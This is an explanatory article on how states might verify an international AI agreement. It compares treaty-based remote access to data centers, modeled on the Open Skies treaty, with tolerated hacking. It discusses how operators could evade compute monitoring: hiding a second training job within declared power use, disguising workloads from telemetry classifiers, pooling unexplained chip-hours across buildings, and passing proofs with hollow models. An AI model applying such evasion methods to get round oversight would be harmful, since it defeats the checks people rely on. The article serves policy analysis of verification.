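# Negotiated remote access to AI facilities as a replacement for tolerated hacking

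## The proposal and the hacking it would replace

Negotiated remote access is a proposed way for one government to check whether another is keeping an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). The government doing the checking, called the observing party, would have a treaty right to receive specified data from the other's AI facilities over a network, within limits agreed in advance. The proposal is modeled on the Treaty on Open Skies, whose members let each other's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory. Alternatively, two governments could sign an AI agreement and rely on their intelligence services to check compliance by hacking, since governments already spy on each other's computer systems. No treaty in force appears to give any state remote access to foreign AI facilities, so the evidence on how such a right might work comes from other fields, mostly nuclear and conventional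 arms control.

### An agreement to check

Whether hacking or negotiated access works better depends on what has to be verified. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) supplies a deliberately demanding case, in which the United States and China would each have to declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of computation and open it to monitoring. The agreement would give each country warning of the other's large runs, and so reduce the risk of strategic surprise, without limiting what either may build. Stricter drafts exist, such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts the scale of training outright. Daley's version is enough to compare the two methods, since a state breaking either kind of agreement would have to hide the same thing,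 a large training run.

A data center is a building or campus that houses computers and the power supply, cooling and cabling they need. For AI, the computers hold thousands of specialized chips wired into a cluster. In a training run, the cluster produces a model by processing a large body of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a run falls under the agreement. Daley names no figure, but Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the most powerful systems of that year at about 10²⁵ FLOP.

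Suppose the threshold were 10²⁵ operations. If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*, the definitions article of a draft AI treaty, rates sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips at 15,840 trillion operations a second, or 990 trillion each. Ten thousand H100s at full speed would cross the threshold in a little under twelve days. At 40 percent of full speed, which is closer to practice, they would need about a month. To calculate this, an observing party has to know how many chips were used, how fast they are, what fraction of full speed they ran at and for how long. If the facility holds twice as many chips as its owner declared, the run can reach the threshold in half the time.

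Data centers already collect much of the information needed to check compliance through telemetry, an automatic stream of readings such as power draw, chip use and network traffic. But Daley points out that one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programs at once, so the same readings can also reveal how fast a country could mobilize its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

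Daley's agreement assumes that both governments prefer less surprise to a better chance of winning. A country that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to warn its rival, and no method of checking will give it one. The agreement is also simplified to two countries, whereas a real one would need the cooperation of other states that host the relevant chips.

### Checking without permission

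States have long used their own intelligence services to check compliance with treaties, without the other side's help. Diplomats call these methods national technical means. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists satellites, aerial photography, seismographs and intelligence-gathering as the methods used for the arms control agreements of the early 1970s. For AI, Wasil and colleagues list satellite and thermal imaging, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. A good estimate of the energy reaching a data center would give a rough estimate of the FLOP it performs, though perhaps one accurate enough to expose only a large violation.

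All of these have known countermeasures. A government can put a data center underground, pump the heat into a lake, or build it inside a power plant where its electricity use does not stand out. A thermal image, however sharp, may show that a building is full of busy chips, but it cannot show whether they are training one enormous model or answering questions for millions of customers. To learn that, the observing party needs an insider or access to the computers.

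Tolerated intrusion is hacking into another state's systems to check its compliance with an agreement, where both governments expect the hacking and neither treats it as a breach. An intelligence service would gain access to the network of a laboratory or data center, read the job schedules and usage logs, and compare them with what the other government had declared. The operator's security staff would still try to keep intruders out, and only the diplomatic response to finding one would change.

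No treaty explicitly provides for tolerated hacking, but some AI proposals come close. The definition of national technical means in *If Anyone Builds It* includes "cyber" capabilities alongside satellite and aerial ones, and its *Article X* says that each party "shall use" the national technical means at its disposal. "Cyber" might cover intercepting traffic outside the other side's systems as well as breaking into them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips with built-in compliance checks, considers it likely that intelligence agencies would try to penetrate foreign militaries and rival agencies to look for violations, and welcomes this as a further layer of defense.

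One reason a government might tolerate being hacked is that it may be unable to prevent it. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report, circulated inside the Trump White House, that found every American AI data center vulnerable to Chinese spying. If the intrusions will happen regardless, a government loses little by agreeing not to treat them as a crisis, and it gains the same tolerance for its own hackers. A state that is keeping its word may also benefit when a rival steals the evidence. The rival may suspect that documents handed over on request were prepared to mislead it, but it has less reason to suspect files its own people took without asking.

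Arms control offers a partial precedent. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found ten clauses in which the parties promise not to interfere with each other's national technical means, such as satellites. All ten are in two-party treaties, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues judge that they made the surveillance legal. The precedent is only partial because a satellite observes from orbit without altering its target, whereas a hacker with enough access to read a data center's logs may also be able to stop a training run. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposed form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, relies on that ability.

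### Open Skies

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice about aerial surveillance in the 1950s. At Geneva on July 21, 1955, President Eisenhower proposed to the Soviet delegates that each country give the other a complete blueprint of its military establishments, then let the other photograph its territory from the air and take the pictures home to study (Eisenhower, 1955, *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*). His stated aim was to guard against surprise attack, and he called the plan only a beginning that could lead to a fuller system of inspection and disarmament.

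The offer can also be read less generously. *Open Skies* (Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues, 2004), the main English-language history of the idea, quotes an assessment that the American bomber force of 1955 had the weapons it needed but lacked an accurate list of targets. The same right of overflight was worth far more to Washington, because Soviet society was closed and American society was open. Premier Nikolai Bulganin gave the Supreme Soviet other reasons to doubt the plan. He said that both countries were so large that either could hide whatever it liked from aerial cameras, and that the plan left out forces stationed in other countries. Both objections apply almost directly to AI, since a government might train its model in an undeclared data center or rent the chips abroad.

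After failing to get permission, the United States flew anyway. Office of the Historian's *U-2 Overflights and the Capture of Francis Gary Powers, 1960*, a US State Department history, dates the first flight of the high-altitude U-2 over Moscow and Leningrad to July 4, 1956. Soviet radar detected the flights, but Moscow said nothing in public because a protest would have drawn attention to its inability to shoot the planes down. This continued for almost four years and is probably the closest historical parallel to tolerated intrusion, although silence out of embarrassment is much weaker than consent.

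The U-2 flights over the Soviet Union ended on May 1, 1960, when a Soviet missile brought down one of the planes and the Soviet authorities captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. Washington claimed that a weather plane had strayed off course. Nikita Khrushchev then revealed that the pilot was alive and the camera system had been recovered. With the evidence public, Khrushchev could no longer ignore the flights without seeming to concede a right to spy, and the Soviet delegation walked out of a Paris summit that was to have discussed Germany and a possible nuclear test ban. Eisenhower defended the flights as necessary as long as there was no open skies agreement. In his May 16 *Statement by the President Concerning the Position Taken by Chairman Khrushchev* (Eisenhower, 1960), he added that the flights had stopped and would not resume, and that the United States had sought agreements in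 Paris that would "eliminate the necessity for all forms of espionage, including overflights."

That is an early statement of the bargain behind negotiated remote access, in which a state that is allowed to look has no need to break in. Nobody tested the bargain, because satellites soon replaced the U-2 and let each superpower photograph the other without permission.

Soviet suspicion continued for decades after the U-2. Dunay and colleagues report that at talks in Stockholm between 1984 and 1986 on monitoring military exercises, a Soviet delegate still called such measures "a legalized means of collecting intelligence data." Twenty days before the talks closed, the chief of the Soviet General Staff announced that Moscow would accept inspection from the air. President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's idea on May 12, 1989, this time for all the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, partly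 to find out whether Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness was real. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Revives Ike's 'Open Skies' Proposal* quoted him as saying the surveillance flights would be "complementing satellites." By 1989, then, the flights were meant to add to espionage and were no longer expected to make it unnecessary.

Governments signed the treaty in Helsinki on March 24, 1992, and it entered into force on January 1, 2002, after late ratifications by Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. Three of its working ideas matter for AI:

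- Quotas fix how many observation flights each state must accept in a year and how many it may carry out.
- A cap on the sensors lets the cameras identify a major weapon system without recording enough detail for close analysis.
- All parties have access to the images, including parties with no reconnaissance satellites of their own.

The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021. China, one of the two governments in Daley's agreement, never joined, so it would have no experience of taking part in the model.

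### From aircraft to networks

In 2017, Code and Dagger's *Russians Over Wichita*, an article on a security news site, raised the possibility that states might one day apply the Open Skies model to computers and give each other virtual tours of the servers from which they launch cyber operations. Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the US National Security Agency, doubted that this was viable but said that "we have to get closer to something like that." Inglis would start with exchanges between policy experts to build some trust. The United States would then learn to work better with its own allies in cyberspace, which Inglis thought could happen fairly quickly. Bringing in Russia and China would come last and be hardest. Inglis also saw a structural problem in applying the model to networks, because no government can speak for everyone active on a given network, whereas few organizations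 can fly aircraft.

Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict at Columbia University, thought definitions might be the biggest obstacle. The tools for stealing information from a system differ little from the tools for attacking it, and no state will willingly expose its spying techniques. Healey added that the United States "has long held that espionage on its own is fair game" in cyberspace. If it still does, a treaty offering access in exchange for an end to hacking would require Washington to give up a practice it considers legitimate. Healey nonetheless favored a cautious attempt, arguing that nothing else had worked.

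The 2017 discussion was about cyber arsenals, not AI, but negotiated access suits AI facilities better. A large training cluster is an industrial plant with an address and an electricity supply, while a hacking arsenal is a collection of files that fits on a laptop and whose value depends on nobody else seeing it. Inglis's worry about who can speak for a network is also less serious when the network belongs to one operator under one government's law, though it partly returns where a cloud company rents the same building to many customers.

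Nobody appears to have published a proposal since then that applies the Open Skies model to AI facilities. Several neighboring schemes would have governments let outsiders check what AI chips are doing:

- Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* describes installing narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centers, in combination with a separate data center that both sides have verified.
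- *If you can't trust then verify* presents a draft by a researcher named Cankaya for letting adversaries verify what goes on inside a data center.
- Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a Global AI Monitoring Network fed by power-grid data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns and voluntary telemetry, with on-site inspection behind it.

The last of these is perhaps the closest to the proposal, but it is modelled on the international bodies that police chemical weapons and nuclear testing. None of the three is based on a fixed number of inspections that one state may make of another. Such a right is therefore extrapolated from observation flights, and it lacks even a detailed design on paper.

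Negotiated access and tolerated hacking differ in legitimacy and coverage. Legitimacy is whether the observing party is entitled to look and can openly use what it finds. A government can show the other side data from a treaty channel and demand an explanation. If it shows a stolen log, it reveals the hole in the other side's defenses and probably loses the source. Coverage is how much of the relevant computing a method reaches and how well it can catch a state that is actively hiding something. Hackers have the advantage here because they choose their own targets and arrive unannounced, while a party with treaty access sees only what the treaty lists, at facilities the other government has declared. But hackers can miss a system that has no outside connection, and they cannot be sure that the files they reach are genuine. How far treaty access falls short of hacking depends first on which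 measurements the observed party agrees to send.

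## What the connection would show and what it would withhold

### The limits on Open Skies sensors

The Open Skies negotiators settled this question for aircraft in Article IV of the *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992). It permits four kinds of sensor: photographic cameras, video cameras, infrared scanners that record heat, and sideways-looking radar. Any other kind needs approval from the commission that the parties set up to run the treaty. The treaty also limits ground resolution, the smallest distance at which two objects still appear separate in an image. It can be no finer than 30 centimeters for both kinds of camera, 50 centimeters for infrared and 3 meters for radar.

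A battle tank is roughly 7 meters long without its gun and 3.5 meters wide. At a resolution of 30 centimeters, a photograph divides it into about 23 by 12 patches, enough for an analyst to tell it from a truck by its turret, but not to see how thick its armor is or what type of gunsight it has. On the radar image, the tank takes up about two patches by one, which shows little more than that something large is parked there. The infrared scanner may show that the engine is warm. An observing party can therefore count the tanks in a barracks and notice when they leave, but it learns little about how to defeat them.

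Article IV controls the equipment as well as the images. Sensors must be commercially available to all parties, so no state can bring a secret instrument and any state can buy the same model and test it. Covers that open only from outside the aircraft keep the crew from using the sensors on the way to and from the observation route. The treaty also bars the aircraft from collecting electronic signals, except those it needs to fly and to run the permitted sensors. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, an official American commentary, the negotiators chose a simple type of infrared scanner because a more sophisticated one might have given other states access to its technology.

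A fixed limit can become outdated. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that satellite images with a resolution of 25 centimeters are now on sale, so a treaty flight takes coarser photographs than the ones people can buy.

For an AI facility, the equivalent of Article IV would be a closed list of measurements, each with a limit on its detail. An operator could supply hourly averages where its own engineers see readings every second, or one total for a building where they see every chip. Both sides would use measuring equipment that either could buy and take apart, and the link would be physically disconnected between sessions. Nobody appears to have proposed figures for these limits. They would be harder to set than the camera limits, because a tank is an object of known size, while in a data center the observing party has to recognize whether a calculation went beyond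 what was allowed.

### How coarse data blurs a threshold

Take a cluster of 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, that runs at 40 percent of full speed (its utilization) for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. The size of the run is the product of these figures:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Suppose the compute threshold is 4 × 10²⁵ and the government says this run falls below it. Whether the observing party can confirm that depends on how precisely it knows each input. The ranges below are invented for illustration, and all assume the party knows the run lasted 90 days.

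| Data supplied | Chips | Utilization | Estimated run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed records | 10,000 | 38–42% | 3.0–3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Rounded figures | 9,000–11,000 | 30–50% | 2.1–4.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Rough figures | 8,000–12,000 | 20–60% | 1.2–5.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Detailed records without the number format | 10,000 | 38–42% | 3.0–6.5 × 10²⁵ |

Only the detailed records show that the run stayed under the threshold. The estimate is calculated by multiplying the inputs, so their errors multiply too, and fairly modest imprecision in two of them makes the highest estimate twice the lowest.

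The number format in the last row is the precision with which a chip stores each number. A chip can process less precise numbers faster. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists the peak speeds of Nvidia's A100 chip as 312 trillion operations a second for 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion for 8-bit integers. If an operator withholds the format, the chip's peak speed is therefore uncertain by a factor of two.

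Sometimes the observing party needs much less data. At full speed, the same cluster can perform at most 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. The chip count, the number format and the dates would be enough to show that such a run stayed below 10²⁶ operations, the threshold a US executive order once set for reports to the government. A state could therefore protect its secrets by keeping its facilities or its runs well below the threshold, but this is unlikely to appeal to a frontier laboratory, whose runs are the ones the agreement is about.

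### Power

Power is probably the easiest reading to collect. A meter on the supply line works with existing chips, and the measurement never passes through a computer that the operator controls. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how tightly total energy use limits the total computation when the operator is trying to cheat.

The difficulty is that the energy cost of an operation varies. It depends on the numbers being multiplied, their format, where in memory they sit and the voltage of the chip. The operator controls all of these, and none of them shows up on an outside meter. An operator can run its declared work as cheaply as the hardware allows and spend the electricity it saves on a second, hidden job. The meter then records a total that an honest but wasteful operator might also have produced. The most that can be hidden this way is

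hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + slack] ÷ r_hidden

where r_high and r_low are the most and the least energy that an operation of the declared work might plausibly take, r_hidden is the least that a hidden operation might take, and the slack is the uncertainty about cooling and idling. The hidden job must also fit into whatever machine time the declared job leaves free.

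Kimpson and colleagues found from measurements on A100 chips that, in the worst case, the hidden work could reach 1.16 times the most the machine could have done in the declared format. (The ratio can exceed 1 because the hidden job may use a faster format.) This assumes every unknown favors the cheater at once, which a real schedule might not achieve. But a schedule designed to match the honest energy total still hid at least 0.41 of capacity. If the chips in the example above behaved like A100s, that share of their capacity over 90 days would be about 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the power readings could not rule out a secret run as large as the declared one.

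The hidden share falls sharply, to 0.059 of capacity (about 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations in the example), if the operator also declares its number format and the observing party can rerun the declared work under the same conditions and place other restrictions on the operator. This figure holds only if the declared work actually ran, which a power meter cannot confirm.

Power readings also reveal more than whether a facility is complying. A building's total consumption shows how large it is and when it expands. Kimpson and colleagues cite experiments that recovered a model's design from a chip's magnetic emissions, and others that did so from power counters read by a program on the same machine. Hourly averages for a whole building would probably hide a model's design but still show when a laboratory was busy.

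### Chip counts, location and utilization

The number of chips in a facility limits what it can do, and an agreement based on a compute threshold could hardly work without a chip count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to get one. Inspectors can visit, count the chips and leave cameras behind to make sure none are removed. This needs no new technology, but it does need people inside the building. Each chip can instead report its own location over the network.

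A server can check a chip's location remotely by sending it a message and timing the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Light travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond through optical fiber, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent can be at most 1,000 kilometers away. An operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. Using several servers in different countries narrows down the position. However, anyone who extracts the key from the chip can have a different device answer from the approved place, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips would protect their keys from a determined state.

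This method reveals only a chip's general location. A full register of chips by site is much more sensitive, because an attacker could use it as a list of targets. A truthful Chinese register would also show how many restricted chips had got past American export controls.

Utilization data turns the ceiling into an estimate. The operator's monitoring software already records it on existing hardware. Its pattern over time also helps show what a cluster is doing, because a long training run tends to keep the whole cluster busy for weeks, while the load from a service that answers customers' questions rises and falls with demand. Naci Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026) mentions a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which an AI model used power, utilization, memory and temperature data to judge whether a cluster was training and how large its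 model was.

The operator controls the chips and software that produce the readings, so the observing party may not be able to trust them. Kimpson and colleagues say that the tamper-resistant monitoring needed for such readings does not exist yet, and that programs that classify workloads from telemetry become less accurate when the operator disguises the work. As a partial remedy, MIRI's *Summary* of the report by Scher and Thiergart, who both work at the research institute, suggests letting the observing party first watch some known jobs run in the building to learn what ordinary work looks like there.

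Scher and Thiergart would combine these data in a method they call compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of everything its chips did, lets the observing party check parts of it, and then shows that the unexplained hours are too few for a violation. In the example, 10,000 chips over 90 days provide 21.6 million chip-hours. If checked records explain 95 percent of them, the chips could perform at most 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations in the remaining 1.08 million chip-hours at the stated speed. One building would therefore stay well below the threshold, but ten such buildings could pool their unexplained hours into a run of 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations, almost exactly at the threshold. A limit on unexplained hours would therefore have to apply to a whole country.

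Such a register is also valuable to a rival. Daley points out that the pattern of outages may show how reliable a country's computing is, and that even totals alone, tracked over time, may reveal how often a laboratory starts a new experiment.

### Traffic between machines

In a large training run, the chips must keep exchanging updates to the model's internal numbers, but chips that answer customers' questions can work in small groups that exchange little with one another. The volume of traffic is therefore a clue to the kind of work the chips are doing, even if nobody reads what the traffic contains.

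Scher and Thiergart consider capping bandwidth, an especially direct use of this difference. Operators might divide a cluster into groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything outside. The slow links could carry text to customers but not the updates that training needs. This takes only minor changes to existing technology, although somebody would have to visit the building to check the wiring. It would also reveal unusually few secrets, since the observing party learns about the cables and very little about the work. But newer training methods need less communication between groups, and the cap becomes less effective as they improve.

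Cankaya's design collects far more evidence but releases far less of it. A piece of glass called an optical splitter copies the light in a fiber-optic cable and sends the copy to a device called a network tap. The tap turns each stretch of traffic into a hash, a short string of characters. The same data always produce the same hash, any change produces a different one, and nobody can practically recover the data from the hash. The operator keeps the traffic, and only the hashes leave the building.

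Later, the observing party picks some of the hashes at random and demands the traffic behind them. The operator has to bring that traffic into a sealed room inside its own facility. There, computers supplied by each side check that the traffic matches its hashes, rerun the recorded work and compare the results. A brief verdict leaves the room. The operator fails the check if it cannot produce the traffic or if the traffic does not match. Because the operator never knows which hashes will be picked, it has to keep honest records of everything, even though the observing party examines only a tiny fraction.

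Cankaya intends the system for existing hardware, ideally at less than 1 percent of that hardware's cost. But it suits serving models to customers much better than training them, and a compute threshold covers training. A service can run in a pod of a few hundred chips with a tap on its outside connection. A training run may fill the whole cluster, so the tap must either surround the cluster or sit on its internal links, which carry enormous amounts of data. For those links, Cankaya suggests recording the light in the fibers only at random moments. The engineering firm Amodo Design is still investigating whether splitters work well enough at such speeds.

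A related paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), covers the first half of the process. In its design, processors from both sides calculate the same hashes and check each other, so neither government has to trust the other's electronics. This produces raw evidence of how the cluster was used, which someone still has to interpret.

Cankaya doubts that totals such as the FLOP in a training run would be enough in a serious agreement, since they reveal little about which models a country is running or for what purpose. That is a fair criticism of compute thresholds. But recording every piece of work, as Cankaya proposes, would require a government to install its rival's equipment throughout its most sensitive buildings. It would be much easier to persuade a government to accept reporting a total.

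### Signed records of the work

The most direct evidence would be a signed record from the chips, listing which program ran, on how many chips and for how many operations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) calls such a record a workload certificate. It is one of six layers of verification in the paper's framework. Others use devices outside the chips, such as network taps and power sensors, or rely on people, such as whistleblower programs. The layers are largely independent, so a cheater would have to defeat several at once. Many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against an attacker.

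A full record of the work would show precisely whether the laboratory had complied, but it would also reveal nearly everything else, including the model's design and how it is trained. Most proposals therefore keep the record in the host country and release only a conclusion. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning part of the declared work in a data center that all parties trust, though they admit that such a facility would be hard to establish. Another method is a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces someone a statement is true without showing why. An operator might in principle use one to prove that a run stayed below the threshold without disclosing anything more.

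Producing these proofs is still very slow. Cankaya cites a system, zkLLM, that took 803 seconds on an A100 chip to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) through a model with 13 billion parameters. The same chip could perform the pass itself in well under a second, and a training run involves an immense number of passes. Cankaya again proposes checking a random sample. Kimpson and colleagues add that an operator can pass some of these proofs with a hollow model that does little real computation.

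The Oxford Martin School judges that rules on data center computations could not be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. An agreement signed now would have to rely mostly on inspectors' counts, power meters and the operator's own logs. A government would also need to know that nobody had altered the data it received over the network, since even the right measurement is useless if it has been tampered with.

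### Reassurance and exposure

In the power measurements, an observer with only a meter could miss more work than the machine could do in the declared format, and could cut that to 6 percent only by learning much more about what the machine was doing. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose argument Daley summarizes, think this tradeoff between verification and secrecy explains why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access may reveal weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a crisis or a war. An agreement is possible only if the least access that would satisfy one side is no more than the other can safely give. Sometimes no such level exists, even though both sides would prefer an agreement to an arms race.

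Coe and Vaynman expect the problem to be worst where a state cannot check from outside and where permitted and forbidden work share a building. Daley illustrates this with a comparison by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, so a satellite can count them without anyone going inside. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who finds out which will also see many legitimate trade secrets. An AI cluster is as easy to spot as a silo, but the work done inside it is as hard to identify as a fermenter's.

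Daley's proposed remedy is filterability. Monitoring is filterable if it can show whether a facility is complying without revealing its other secrets, and if the observed party can check for itself what the other side collected, kept and passed on. A promise from inspectors to ignore what they should not see would not count. The Open Skies cameras come close to meeting this definition because their lenses cannot resolve a gunsight, so inspectors need not promise to ignore it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* takes nearly the opposite approach. Its technical body must give everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. This suits two governments that each want to reach their own verdict, but it gives a facility's main rival everything the facility discloses.

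Even filtered data may permit collateral inference, in which the observing party learns secrets unrelated to compliance from data supplied to show compliance. It can combine a modest disclosure with satellite images, job advertisements, research papers and shipping records. It can also store the data and analyze them again later with better software. A government that agrees to send its hourly power figures has to consider what the observing party will be able to learn from them with the AI systems of five years from now.

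Daley expects this to produce a feedback loop. The observed party fears what its rival could infer, so it offers less data. The observing party is then less certain about compliance and asks for more. Better monitoring technology can make an agreement harder to reach, because better analysis extracts more secrets as well as more certainty from the same data, and the observed party then offers still less. Opponents of the agreement at home can also point to whatever doubt remains and demand a higher standard of proof.

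Harack (2026), lead author of the Oxford Martin School report, is more optimistic, and argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI agreements credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. The two views may be closer than they look, because Daley also wants such tools built and tested. They differ mainly on how much information would still leak, and there is some recent evidence on that.

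### How much a minimal answer leaks

*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an AI auditor that reads an organization's private files and answers an outsider's simple true-or-false questions about them. The outsider gets signed answers but never sees the files. Because an outsider could reconstruct the files from enough answers, the system limits how many questions anyone can ask. The paper includes a proof that this limit keeps the leak to about 80 bits per session.

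The auditor may also reply that it is unsure or that an error occurred, which makes four possible answers. Each answer can carry at most two bits, so forty answers could convey at most 80 bits, or about ten characters of ordinary text. The files that store a large AI model run to trillions of bits, far too many to steal at 80 bits a session.

The limit gives much weaker protection against strategic discoveries. One bit is enough to reveal whether a building does military work, or whether a laboratory has stopped training for lack of chips. Eighty well-chosen bits could be worth more to an intelligence service than a large volume of logs, and every new session would add another 80. The treaty would have to restrict which questions the observing party may ask as well as how many. One version of the system also sends some of the data to the company that runs the AI model, which a government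 would be unlikely to accept if the company were foreign.

The 80 bits are a proved upper limit on what one channel can leak, not a measurement of what a skilled adversary learned. Daley mentions other recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but does not think it settles whether a whole treaty system could withstand a hostile state, which would have years to combine many channels. Cankaya's design has a small leak of a different kind. A dishonest checking computer can block the verdict by reporting a wrong result, and each such failure leaks one bit to the other side. The parties would need to agree on how many failures to treat as accidental.

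### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia makes most of the chips in question, and the dispute over its location software is probably the closest thing so far to a real test of whether governments will consent to telemetry. In May 2025, members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced AI chips to verify their location to prevent smuggling to China. That summer, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market (Tang 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). The regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology" (quoted in Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia categorically denied that its chips contain back doors, which are hidden ways into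 a system that its maker leaves open (CPO Magazine, *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*).

By December 2025 Nvidia had nevertheless built software that could tell which country a chip was in. TechInformed reports that the software combines readings from the chip with the time taken to reach Nvidia's servers. Customers could choose whether to install it. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) cites software experts who thought Nvidia could add location checks without weakening the security of its products. Nvidia released the software to all customers in May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence.

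The American chipmakers' trade association also objected, calling the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that of course they could do it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, says that prototypes already work on the H100 and that chips already transmit their temperature and power use. The technology does not seem to be the obstacle, at least for an honest operator.

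On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its data center chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reports that Fleet Intelligence data will support audits by the US Commerce Department and help enforce a rule, then eleven days old, against supplying large amounts of computing power to companies barred from buying the chips.

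This is very different from negotiated remote access. The data go to an American company and can reach an American agency, no other government receives anything comparable, and the cloud companies must consent in order to do business. Still, the Chinese complaint suggests what a treaty would have to address. The regulator objected to both tracking and remote shutdown, and a government that suspects the chips has little reason to trust a program running on them. Separate meters and taps, connected by a link that can physically carry data only one way, could report on a cluster without being able to switch it off.

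One company, under pressure from one government, also changed the software from optional to compulsory in about a year. A state that agrees to send a few harmless readings may reasonably expect the list to grow in the same way. Article IV required any new type of sensor or sharper camera to go before a commission on which every party sat, including those that would be photographed.

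## How often access may be used and what that can catch

### Flights under Open Skies

Article III of the *Treaty on Open Skies* gives each state a passive quota of flights it must accept each year and an active quota of flights it may carry out. The active quota cannot exceed the passive one. The treaty's Annex A, *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances*, sets passive quotas of 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, 12 for Germany and 2 for Portugal. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017), these numbers loosely follow the size of each state's territory.

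Article III also gives any two states the right to the same number of flights over each other. A state may use no more than half of its active quota on a single country, and may take up no more than half of the flights that country has to accept. The United States could therefore fly over Russia and Belarus at most 21 times a year.

Open Skies flights were lopsided. Dunay and colleagues report that almost every party wanted to fly over Russia and Ukraine, while the first allocation included no flights over Portugal or Iceland. That allocation gave the United States eight flights over Russia and Belarus, and gave them four over the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020) cites a State Department estimate that the United States flew over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia flew over the United States. States do not have to use their whole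 quota, as the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* points out, and the parties renegotiate the allocation every year, though they failed to agree on one for 2018. Remote access to AI facilities would probably become lopsided too, because the government that can learn less from its rival's newspapers and company reports has more use for a treaty right to access.

### Turning a flight into a session

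Article VI governs individual flights. The table compares its main rules with versions that might suit AI facilities. Nobody appears to have negotiated or published such rules for AI, so the right-hand column is only a starting point.

| | Open Skies flight | Possible remote session |
|---|---|---|
| One use of the quota | One flight, up to a maximum distance | One connection to one facility, for a fixed list of readings |
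| Choice of target | Observing party may view any point on the territory | Observing party may pick any declared facility |
| Notice | 72 hours before arrival, then at least 24 hours between flight plan and takeoff | Minutes or hours |
| Length | Flight ends within 96 hours of arrival | 96 hours of live readings, plus stored ones |
| Overlap | One flight at a time | One session at a time |
| Staying on one target | No circling, and no crossing the same point more than once | No second session at a facility straight after the first |

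The right to view any point was hard to win. According to Dunay and colleagues, the Soviet Union proposed closing some areas on national security grounds but found no support, even among its allies. The final treaty lets the observed party ask for a different route, height or time for safety reasons, but not put any place off limits. Trial flights passed over the White House and over Russian missile silos. A right of access to "any declared facility" is much weaker, because the observed party writes the list and a quota gives no access to facilities left off it.

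The 96-hour limit is also a worse fit for AI than for aircraft. One photograph is enough to record a tank, but a compute threshold applies to a total that builds up over months. The cluster of 10,000 chips in the earlier example performs about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations in 96 hours, or 3.5 percent of a threshold of 4 × 10²⁵. An observing party that saw only those four days would know that a big job was running, but the observed party could reply that the job would stop well short of the threshold. A session would have to include a record of how much computation the job had already used.

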